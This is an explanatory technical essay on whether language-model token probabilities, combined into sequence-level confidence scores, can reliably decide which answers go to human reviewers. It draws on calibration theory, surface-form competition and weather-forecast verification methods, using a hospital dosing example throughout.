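# Whether sequence-level language model confidence is a sound basis for deferring to humans

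## How token probabilities become a score for escalating cases

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time and computes a probability for each piece. Software can combine those probabilities into a single number for the whole answer, and any such number is called *sequence-level confidence*. An organization that cannot pay people to check every answer can release the high-scoring ones and send the rest to a reviewer.

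Model providers have recommended using token probabilities to decide which cases people should review. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, suggested classifying news headlines automatically above a threshold and sending the less certain ones to manual review. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) described accepting a classification only when the model's probability exceeds a level such as 90%. A mislabeled headline does little harm. It is much harder to judge whether the same number is good enough to decide which patients' questions a pharmacist looks at, and the answer depends on what the number represents.

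### From a prompt to token probabilities

*Tokens* are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) gives the formula for the probability of token *i*:

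pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With only three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the same logits, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top probability to about 0.87. Scores should therefore be compared only when they are computed at the same temperature.

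Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the next step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. It picks "all", adds it to the text and computes new probabilities, which give "the" 0.77. Each probability is conditional on all the text before it, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole continuation. For "all the", that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

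### Five ways to combine them

Suppose a hospital's message service asks a model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, and the model replies "4 grams per day", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99 for the four tokens. The second probability is low because "g" was a close alternative to "grams". The natural logarithms of the probabilities are −0.105, −0.511, −0.223 and −0.010. The five usual scores follow.

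| Score | Formula for n tokens | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood (product) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.428 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | −0.849 |
| Length-normalized likelihood (geometric mean) | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), or exp(sum of logs / n) | 0.809 |
| Perplexity | exp(−sum of logs / n) | 1.24 |
| Lowest token probability | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.60 |

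The product of an answer's token probabilities is the model's probability of writing exactly that answer. Programmers work with the sum of logs because a product of several hundred fractions becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The product can only fall as an answer gets longer, which is the usual reason for taking the geometric mean. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean, so a lower value means more confidence. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that raw perplexity values depend on the model and the subject matter, and rescales them to a range of 0 to 10 before using them. Sign conventions also vary. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) negates the log-likelihood and treats the result as an uncertainty, so a higher value means less confidence.

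The five formulas produce only three different rankings of answers. The product of the token probabilities and the sum of their logs always rank answers in the same order. The geometric mean and perplexity also share a ranking, if lower perplexity is treated as higher confidence. The lowest token probability gives the third. Formulas that share a ranking are interchangeable, but switching between rankings can change which cases a person sees.

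In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of formula can make a large difference. They asked five models to solve 1,055 Python problems and measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length-normalized score had an AUROC of 0.58 and the lowest token probability 0.76. For GPT-4o, the length-normalized score did slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.71. On a benchmark of factual claims, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that the average log-likelihood was the best of the token-based scores. A sixth option is the plain average of the token probabilities, which is 0.82 in the paracetamol example. It is never lower than the geometric mean, and *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that it may be overconfident. No formula has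 proved best in general, so an operator has to test the candidates on the task at hand.

The score also depends on which tokens are counted. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model correctly gave the blue heart emoji and its name in a 14-token reply, and the token probabilities multiplied to 0.72. A colon and line break lowered the product the most. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured the effect of counting such tokens. Their model wrote each answer into a fixed form with a separate answer field. The average log-probability of the tokens in that field had an AUROC of 0.80. When the average covered everything the model wrote, including the form's punctuation and a longer explanation, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

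These results fit a point that Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) make in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*. Sequence likelihood is the model's probability that this exact string follows the prompt, so it depends on how likely the phrasing is as well as the content, and a correct answer in awkward words can score low.

### Who can compute the score, and what competes with it

All of these scores require token probabilities, which the makers of closed models increasingly withhold. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them and that Google's Gemini did so at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.1 Pro. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that xAI's interface accepts the request but silently returns nothing. It also reports that only OpenAI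 still supplies the probabilities for its newest models, and from GPT-5.1 onward only with reasoning switched off. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) have since found, in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, that OpenAI's interface rejects the request for GPT-6 Astra. An operator who wants to escalate cases using these scores may have to use an older model or one with open weights.

Later studies compare token-based scores with three alternatives. *Verbalized confidence* is the confidence level that the model states, in words or numbers, when asked. *Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree in meaning, and each repeat takes more compute. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) lists these two and token-based scores as the main families of confidence signal. The third alternative is a *probe*,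 a small classifier trained on graded examples to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, so it requires access to the model's internals.

### One case through the gate

An *escalation gate* is a rule that releases an answer when its score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. Suppose the hospital uses the geometric mean and has set its threshold at 0.85 after reviewing how past answers turned out. The model answers the patient's question with "4 grams per day", and software computes a score of 0.809 from the four token probabilities. That is below the threshold, so the draft goes to a pharmacist, who sees that the dose is right and approves it. With a threshold of 0.80, the patient would have received the same answer without waiting for the review.

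None of these steps involved checking the dose against pharmacology. The score was low mainly because the model also gave substantial probability to "g". A wrong dose in more predictable wording could have scored 0.92 and been sent to the patient without human review.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trust-or-escalate decision in content moderation and distinguishes four outcomes. Releasing a correct answer incurs no penalty, while releasing a wrong one incurs the full penalty for a missed error. Escalating any answer incurs a penalty for the review, which catches the error if the answer is wrong and gains nothing if it is correct, as in the paracetamol case.

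Two numbers describe the gate over many cases. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) defines both for a threshold τ and calls the second "risk".

coverage(τ) = cases scoring at least τ / all cases

retained error rate(τ) = wrong answers scoring at least τ / cases scoring at least τ

Raising τ lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually also lowers the error rate among the retained answers, but it can raise that rate if the stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

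Alves and Vermeersch, of the consultancy Egen, tested Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, on about 10,700 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension. The model answered 81% correctly. A gate built on a probe, with its threshold at 0.53, had a coverage of 62% and a retained error rate of 5%. Per 1,000 cases, it would release 621 answers, about 31 of them wrong, and send 379 to reviewers, 43% of them wrong. Reviewers would find errors more than twice as often as they would in a random sample.

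### Three claims a gate can rest on

People who defend using the score to escalate cases may be claiming that it is the probability that an answer is right, that it ranks answers correctly, or that acting on it beats reviewing every answer or none. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The remaining sections test all three.

A score has *calibration* if it matches how often answers are correct, so that 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. An operator who sets a threshold of 0.9 on such a score can expect the answers at or above it to be right at least 90% of the time. But there is no general reason to expect calibration from a raw token score. The average of a calibrated score over all cases must equal the share of correct answers. On practically every answer of several tokens, the product of the token probabilities is smaller than the lowest one, which is smaller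 than their geometric mean. These three scores therefore have different averages on a given set of such answers, so at most one of them can be calibrated, and possibly none is. OpenAI's guide gives an example in which a model assigned 99.6% probability to its judgment that an article held enough information to answer a question, although the article covered the question only in part. The guide notes that this figure measures certainty in the classification, not its correctness.

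*Discrimination* requires only that right answers tend to score above wrong ones, and AUROC measures how often they do. The score need not be a probability. A score can easily have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. In the Gemma experiment, a score of 0.81 for every answer would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's own stated confidence came close to this. Its average gap from observed accuracy was only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57, and no threshold on it produced released answers that were 90% right. The probe was much worse calibrated, with an average gap of 0.22, but had an AUROC of 0.88.

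Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. *Recalibration* fits a map from raw scores to observed frequencies on cases with known outcomes, and it cut the probe's gap to 0.006. It cannot fix a bad ranking. Shen proves that any strictly increasing map leaves the available combinations of coverage and retained error rate unchanged.

A decent AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over all thresholds, while a high-stakes gate uses a strict one. In the Gemma experiment, token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80. A gate using it could release 72% of the answers at 90% accuracy but only 15% at 95%, because some wrong answers were among the highest scores. On six other question sets, where the model was right less often, the share at 95% was 0.3%, so almost every answer would go to a human. These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might do better.

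*Value* takes into account the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. If reviewers catch every error they see, a gate beats reviewing everything only while a missed error costs less than one review divided by the error rate among released cases. At a 5% error rate, that limit is 20 reviews. The probe's gate also has to beat reviewing nothing, which requires a missed error to cost more than one review divided by the error rate among the cases it sends for review. At 43%, that minimum is about 2.3 reviews. Bachar and colleagues put a missed moderation error at about 1.6 reviews, a business estimate based on lost customers. Missing a dangerous dose costs far more than 20 reviews, so the hospital should either review everything or find a gate that makes far fewer mistakes.

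Even when escalating low-confidence cases saves money, the confidence score may not be the reason. In a study by do Rosario and Atef, a cheap model checked 495 claims against evidence and passed its less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra, a larger model that took the place of a human reviewer. The combination matched the larger model's accuracy, to within the study's precision, at about a third of the cost. Then they escalated the same share of claims at random, which did just as well. The saving therefore came from how many claims they escalated, and the confidence score made no difference detectable in their sample.

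## What theory says the score measures

Sequence likelihood measures how likely text is to come next "according to the training data", as Lin and colleagues put it, not whether that text is true. A high score may still accompany a true answer, and theorists have worked out some conditions under which it should.

### One meaning, several strings

Suppose a model can answer two questions only in the following ways.

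| Question | Possible answer | Probability of the string | Probability of its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the capital of France? | Paris | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| | It's Paris | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| | The capital is Paris | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| | Rome | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2. A counting problem | 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | 8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The most likely string scores 0.40 on question 1 and 0.55 on question 2, so a gate with a threshold of 0.50 sends "Paris" to a person and releases "7". The gate has the two cases the wrong way round, because the model puts 85% of its probability on one answer to question 1 and only 55% on its answer to question 2. The score for question 1 is lower because that 85% is split among three ways of naming the city, while the model has only one way of writing the number.

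Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so every additional valid wording takes probability from the others. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it scores poorly because "bathtub", which is not on the list, is a much more common wording. They also report that GPT-3, asked for the most populous nation in North America, ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

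*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition by taking the total probability of all synonyms of each listed answer, subtracting the probability of the listed wording, and adding up the differences. For "Paris", the difference is 0.45. According to the same paper, competition cannot change the option a model picks if the probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. That condition is enough for a multiple-choice test, which compares answers to one question. But a gate compares answers to different questions, each with its own number of wordings, so competition can make it put cases in the wrong order without changing any answer.

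To correct for wording, Holtzman and colleagues divided an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic cue, such as "the answer is:". This compensates for the low probability of rare phrases. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on a test of common sense from 61% to 67% but lowered it on an easy set of school science questions from 74% to 63%. It can evidently remove useful information along with the effect of the wording.

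It helps to split the score into two factors:

probability of the string = probability of its meaning × share of that meaning expressed in this wording

The score is 0.85 × 0.47 for "Paris" and 0.55 × 1 for "7". An operator wants the first factor. The second varies from question to question, so it distorts the ranking, which recalibration cannot repair. Recalibration could remove the second factor if it were the same for every question.

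### Why training calibrates token probabilities

A *base model*, one trained only to predict text, learns by reducing its *cross-entropy loss*. For each token of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. This loss rewards calibration. Suppose that, over many passages, the model gives the next token a probability of 0.70, but that token follows only 60% of the time. If all other tokens are counted as one alternative, the average loss is 0.696. It would be 0.673 if the model gave a probability of 0.60 instead. Because training reduces the loss, it tends to correct such miscalibration.

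In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this intuition for predictors in general. A *proper loss*, such as cross-entropy, is one that a forecaster minimizes on average by stating the true probabilities. The researchers showed that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no gentle adjustment of its outputs would reduce such a loss by much. The theorem does not require the predictor to be the best possible one, which matters because no real language model is.

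*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a form of calibration for whole strings. It considers all the strings to which a model gives more than some fixed probability, and compares how often they appear in the training text with how often the model writes them. The difference equals the slope of the training loss as one scales all those probabilities up or down together, so a model at a minimum of its loss should show almost no difference. The paper stresses that this kind of calibration is weak, since it concerns a single threshold and a model that gave every string the same probability would satisfy it.

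Even if every token probability matched the training text exactly, their product would be the probability of one exact string, not the probability that the answer is right. If "Paris" followed the question 40% of the time and two other wordings of the same answer followed it another 45% of the time, the chance of a correct answer would be 85%. An operator who read the 0.40 score for "Paris" as that chance would underestimate it by 45 points.

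Real models' token probabilities are also imperfect, and small errors can build up. A base model is trained to predict each token from text that people wrote, but when it answers a question, it predicts each token from text it has just written, including any errors. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare the average uncertainty of a model's own writing (its entropy) with its average loss on human text, which should be equal. They restate an earlier result that if a model's distance from the true distribution is ε, the two can differ by up to ε + √(εt) at the t-th token. When ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.21 at the fourth token and 1.01 at the hundredth. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) concludes that, in the worst case, even a small loss may give little control over what a model generates.

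Cao and colleagues did find this drift, though the worst case is not the usual one. They tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. Entropy rose above the loss as the text grew longer, and on the articles and stories it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. They estimate that cutting the error tenfold on such text could take ten billion times as much data. These results are averages over continuations of up to 1,024 tokens, so they give little reason to worry about a four-token dose. They do show that a model can predict tokens well and still assign poor probabilities to long passages.

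### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed theory of how token training could produce usable confidence. The theory starts with a function B that assigns every possible answer to a group. B can be any grouping, but in practice the researchers want one that puts answers with the same meaning together, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". For sentence-length answers, they used a second language model to assign the groups.

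The probability of a group is the sum over its strings:

π(k) = sum of p(z | question) over all strings z that B puts in group k

The *semantic confidence* on a question is the probability of the largest group, which is 0.85 for question 1 and 0.55 for question 2. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.85, the largest group contains the right answer 85% of the time.

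Now suppose the largest group is right on only 75% of those questions. A simple adjustment corrects this by multiplying the probability of every string in the largest group by 0.53 whenever semantic confidence is 0.85, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to one. The three Paris strings drop to 0.35, 0.22 and 0.18, for a total of 0.75, and "Rome" rises to 0.25. The proportions among the three wordings stay the same, and the average loss falls by 0.034.

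Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any model, any grouping B and any set of questions, the model is perfectly calibrated over the groups if and only if no reweighting of this kind would lower its loss. The proof differentiates the loss with respect to a small reweighting. The derivative is zero for every such reweighting only if confidence and accuracy agree, on average, at every level of confidence. Because the loss is convex in the log probabilities, larger reweightings can't lower it either when these derivatives are all zero. They also prove an approximate version, which implies that if the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points, some reweighting would lower the loss by at least 0.02.

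The theorem does not establish that any actual model has already made these improvements. The argument therefore assumes that training leaves no improvement that the model could easily have learned. Nakkiran and colleagues find this plausible because it is a much weaker assumption than optimality. They cite a theorem on a similar process in which slightly larger networks capture the gains that small ones can represent, but they do not prove the assumption for language models. It must hold on each set of test questions separately, as well as on the training text as a whole.

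Whether a reweighting is easy to learn depends on how a model writes. It cannot adjust the probability of a whole string directly. To make Paris answers less likely, it has to act at the first token, before the city's name has appeared. The required adjustment is to multiply each candidate token's probability by

1 + (c − 1) × g

and rescale. Here c is the factor applied to the group (0.53 in the example), and g is the chance that the answer will end up in that group if this token comes next. "Rome" has a g of 0, so its weight stays at 1. "Paris" has a g of 1, so its weight is 0.53. An opening word that led to Paris half the time would get about 0.76.

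There is also a proof that this small calculation is enough, given the values of g. It is still a conjecture that a model able to produce those values will learn the adjustment. The theory's central condition is therefore that the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. It does not have to be able to identify the correct meaning. This condition is plausible for a question about the capital of France but much less so for a long calculation because, as Nakkiran and colleagues put it, a model that reasons in writing cannot predict its final answer before it has finished.

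The full claim, that base models will be calibrated over meanings when they satisfy this condition, is a heuristic, and only parts of it have been proved. Tests have supported it, since nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained and reasoning models were not.

### From the meaning back to one string

This supports using a gate, but not one based on sequence likelihood. The calibrated quantity is the total probability of all strings with the same meaning, which nobody can list in full. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated it by drawing 50 answers to each question and counting how many fell into the largest group. This method, sampling agreement, takes extra compute and is imprecise. If the true value is 0.85, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 50 samples and 11 with ten.

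The guarantee might extend to the single string in one way. A string can never be more probable than its meaning, so an answer with a sequence likelihood of 0.80 has a semantic confidence of at least 0.80. A gate on the string therefore seems able to err only by deferring too often.

The argument fails because calibration is an average over a set of questions, and the gate does not release a representative sample of that set. Imagine 100 questions on which the model's semantic confidence is 0.90. Half ask for numbers, and the model gets 82% of them right. The other half ask for names, and it gets 98% right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it is calibrated on the whole set. The numbers score 0.90 because each has only one wording, but the names score 0.50 because each has several. A gate at 0.80 therefore releases only the numbers, and 18% of those are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues sketch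 an extension under which a model would be calibrated on each kind of question separately, provided it could easily tell the kinds apart. That would rule out this example, but the extension rests on the same unproved steps.

Many operators take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes even the lower bound. If the model's wrong answer to question 1 were "The capital is Rome", with four tokens and the same total probability of 0.15, its length-normalized likelihood would be 0.62. That is higher than the 0.40 for the correct one-token answer, "Paris".

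### How a wrong answer can score high

Splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer mostly causes needless reviews. Wrong answers that score high are more dangerous, and the theory helps predict which errors these will be.

Simple ignorance should not make a base model confidently wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a base model that has learned the general pattern of dates, and has never seen a particular person's birthday, should spread its probability over the whole year. Each date then gets about 0.3%, so any sensible confidence threshold would send the answer to a person. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's own birthday in three attempts, as we would expect if it drew its answers from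 a spread-out distribution.

A misconception that is common in the training text raises a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose nine out of ten documents repeat a dose limit that regulators have since lowered, and the tenth gives the new limit. A model that gives the old limit a probability of 0.90 and the new one 0.10 has an average loss of 0.33 on those documents. If the probabilities were reversed, its loss would be 2.08. Training therefore pushes the model toward high confidence in the outdated figure. Sampling several answers would not reveal the error, since about nine out of ten would repeat it.

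This is consistent with the theorem, in which the "right" answer is whatever text like the training text contains. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore exempt TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, from their prediction. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) defend the likelihood score in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, but they also acknowledge that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer when the training data are consistent but inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some common misconceptions, but an operator cannot tell from the score which ones remain.

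An ambiguous question can also give a wrong answer a high score. The probability of an answer is an average over the possible readings of the question, weighted by how common each reading is. Say a patient asks how much paracetamol she can take in a day. In 90% of similar text the person is a healthy adult, for whom the model gives "4 grams" a probability of 0.95. In the other 10% the person weighs too little for that dose, and the probability is 0.05. The score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.86. If this patient is one of the 10%, she gets the wrong dose with a score above the hospital's threshold of 0.85.

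*Why Don't You Know?* separates these effects in a controlled experiment with 539 questions, each written in three versions. One version was clear and had a single correct answer. Another accepted any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third left out a detail needed to answer it, so graders counted only a request for clarification as correct. The experiment measured how well each confidence score picks out wrong answers for rejection, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, sequence likelihood achieved 0.58 on the clear questions, 0.42 on the questions with several valid answers, and 0.44 when the clear and ambiguous questions were mixed. The corresponding figures for perplexity were 0.56, 0.37 and 0.42.

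All 16 methods in the experiment did worse on questions with several valid answers and on ambiguous questions, including the methods that group answers by meaning. Grouping cannot help when the right answers differ in meaning, as "camel" and "scorpion" do when the question asks for a desert animal. Having several valid answers led to low confidence in right answers, while ambiguity allowed high confidence in wrong ones, so no single adjustment of the threshold can fix both problems.

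An ambiguous question also calls for a different response, which is to ask the user what she meant. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that a system should detect ambiguity by listing the question's plausible interpretations, because answers can be redundant or even misleading as evidence of ambiguity. A pharmacist would think to ask for the patient's weight, but would see the case only if the gate deferred it.

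### When only one wording is possible

The case for sequence likelihood is much stronger when an answer can take only one form, because the wording factor is then 1 and the probability of the string equals the probability of its meaning. Multiple choice is the clearest example, since the whole answer is a single letter. Nakkiran and colleagues treat it as a special case of their theory. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4, before reinforcement learning, was well calibrated on questions with options A to D.

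Aichberger and colleagues offer a more general justification. They start from a scoring rule that gives a forecaster a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the one it considered most likely and 1 otherwise. When answers are drawn from the model itself, the expected penalty is one minus the probability of the model's most likely string. The likelihood of a string is therefore a principled measure of uncertainty, provided that the string is the model's most likely one. Finding that string exactly is infeasible, so they approximate it by taking the most probable token at every step.

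The derivation covers the randomness in a given model's answers but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong, which Aichberger and colleagues consider too hard to estimate. It also treats each string as a separate answer, so if "Paris" is the most likely answer, "It's Paris" incurs the full charge. The expected charge is therefore 0.60 on question 1 and 0.45 on question 2, which again puts the two questions in the wrong order. Applying the same rule to groups of strings with the same meaning gives charges of 0.15 and 0.45, which is the right order. Aichberger and colleagues also define this version but leave a detailed study of it for later because it requires many samples.

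Their experiments suggest that the likelihood of a single string is nevertheless hard to beat. They tested six models on trivia, search queries and elementary math, comparing this likelihood with five measures that each used ten sampled answers. The single string had the highest average AUROC, 0.72 against 0.71 for the best competitor, and came first in 13 of 18 comparisons. This conflicts with the theory less than it seems to, because the competitors measured the spread of the whole distribution, not the size of the largest group, and ten samples give only a rough estimate of that spread. The string's likelihood is slightly the wrong quantity, but it is computed exactly, so it can be more useful than a noisy estimate of a better one.

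The format of the answer made a bigger difference than the choice of measure. With the same language model as judge, the single-string score's AUROC fell from 0.70–0.73 for short phrases to 0.56–0.65 for full sentences. Competition between wordings probably explains part of that drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because the measures that group answers by meaning also lost much of their accuracy on full sentences.

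An operator can often create the favorable case by restricting the form of the answer. The hospital's model gave "4" a probability of 0.90, and only the words after it lowered the score below the threshold. If the model had to give only a number of grams, and the new format left that probability unchanged, the correct dose would score 0.90 and reach the patient without review, but so would the outdated limit from the nine documents out of ten.

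## How forecast verification judges a confidence score

There are theoretical reasons to expect some high-scoring answers to be wrong, but we can only learn how many from a record of scored and checked answers. Meteorologists have long kept such records of their own forecasts, and their methods also apply to an escalation gate if we treat the confidence score as the forecast probability that an answer is correct. This works for any score between 0 and 1, even one that wasn't designed as a probability.

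Suppose pharmacists check 1,000 of the hospital model's answers. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the score takes only three values.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 500 | 470 | 30 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |

The score is overconfident at every level, by 4 points at the top and 25 at the bottom. It still ranks the groups correctly.

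### The Brier score

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known, with a right answer coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, it rewards exaggeration. For example, if a certain kind of answer is right 94% of the time, a forecaster who states 0.94 receives an average penalty of 0.113, while one who states 1.00 receives only 0.06.

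Under a *proper* rule, as under the proper losses used in training, stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other statement raises the penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. His solution was to square the distance:

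Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

For answers that are right 94% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.94 gives an average squared error of 0.0564, and a stated confidence of 0.98 gives 0.0580. The difference, 0.0016, is the square of the 0.04 exaggeration.

In the hospital's record, each right answer scored 0.98 adds 0.0004 to the total, and each wrong answer scored 0.98 adds 0.9604. The three groups add 29, 51 and 62, so the Brier score is 142 / 1,000, or 0.142. The 200 wrong answers account for 92% of the score.

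The model's Brier score means little without a baseline. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.80, the overall share of right answers, would produce a Brier score of 0.16. The model's score is 11% better than this baseline, which uses no information about individual answers. If the model were right 98% of the time, giving every answer 0.98 would produce a score of about 0.02. Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty are therefore not comparable.

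The logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, applies the cross-entropy loss to right and wrong answers. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four institutions' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency did better than Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, at 0.184 against 0.193, but the Korean agency's logarithmic score was infinite. If software rounds a token-based confidence score to 1.00, a single wrong answer at that confidence also makes the logarithmic score infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecast is for.

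### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A poor Brier score can come from stating the wrong probabilities or from failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. In 1973 Murphy, another meteorologist, found a way to measure the two faults separately, and weather services still use his method. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) applied it to British temperature forecasts from AI and physics-based models.

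Siegert gives the formulas in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*. Let *n* be the number of answers in a group, *N* the total number of answers, *p* the group's score, *r* the group's share of right answers and *R* the share of right answers overall. The sums run over the groups.

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n / N) × (p − r)²

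resolution = Σ (n / N) × (r − R)²

uncertainty = R × (1 − R)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the average, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence score can change it.

| Score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.5 × 0.04² = 0.0008 | 0.5 × 0.14² = 0.0098 |
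| 0.90 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 | 0.3 × 0² = 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125 | 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0245 |
| Total | 0.0163 | 0.0343 |

With an uncertainty of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, the Brier score is 0.0163 − 0.0343 + 0.16 = 0.142, as before.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) outlines the two steps that lead to the formula. Within a group, the average penalty is the variance of the outcomes, r(1 − r), plus the squared gap, (p − r)². Averaged over all groups, the squared gaps give the reliability term, 0.0163. The variances average 0.1257, which is the variance that remains after grouping the answers by score. By a standard identity, this equals the total variance, 0.16, minus the variance between groups, 0.0343.

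The lowest-confidence group supplies 77% of the reliability term and 71% of the resolution, so both totals mostly reflect answers that almost any gate would send to a pharmacist. The highest-confidence group, whose answers patients may receive unchecked, supplies only 5% of the reliability term.

Siegert shows that Murphy's terms are also differences between the Brier scores of three forecasts. The raw confidence scores have a Brier score of 0.142. A corrected forecast, which replaces each confidence score with its group's share of right answers, has a Brier score of 0.1257, and a constant forecast of 0.80 has one of 0.16. Reliability is the raw forecast's Brier score minus the corrected forecast's, and resolution is the constant forecast's Brier score minus the corrected forecast's.

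This form of the formula allows comparison with a tougher baseline than the constant. Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with the best fallback that is easily available, and shows how much this can matter with forecasts of European summer temperatures. On a similar scoring rule, their resolution was 0.079 when measured against the long-term average, but 0.043 against a simple projection from the previous summer. The hospital's fallback might be to send every question about doses to a pharmacist and release the model's answers to the rest. A confidence score that adds nothing to this fallback is not worth computing, even if it easily beats a constant.

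### Reliability diagrams

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of right answers against the score. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The hospital's three points, at (0.98, 0.94), (0.90, 0.80) and (0.70, 0.45), all lie below the diagonal.

Real token-based scores rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst has to group similar ones into bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew the diagram for 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three versions looked drastically different. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts did not solve the problem, which can persist in large data sets.

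Their alternative is *isotonic regression*, which uses the data to set the bins so that the estimated share of right answers never falls as the score rises. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes the usual algorithm. It sorts the cases by score and puts each in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher observed frequency than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and assigns them their combined frequency. It repeats this until no such pair remains.

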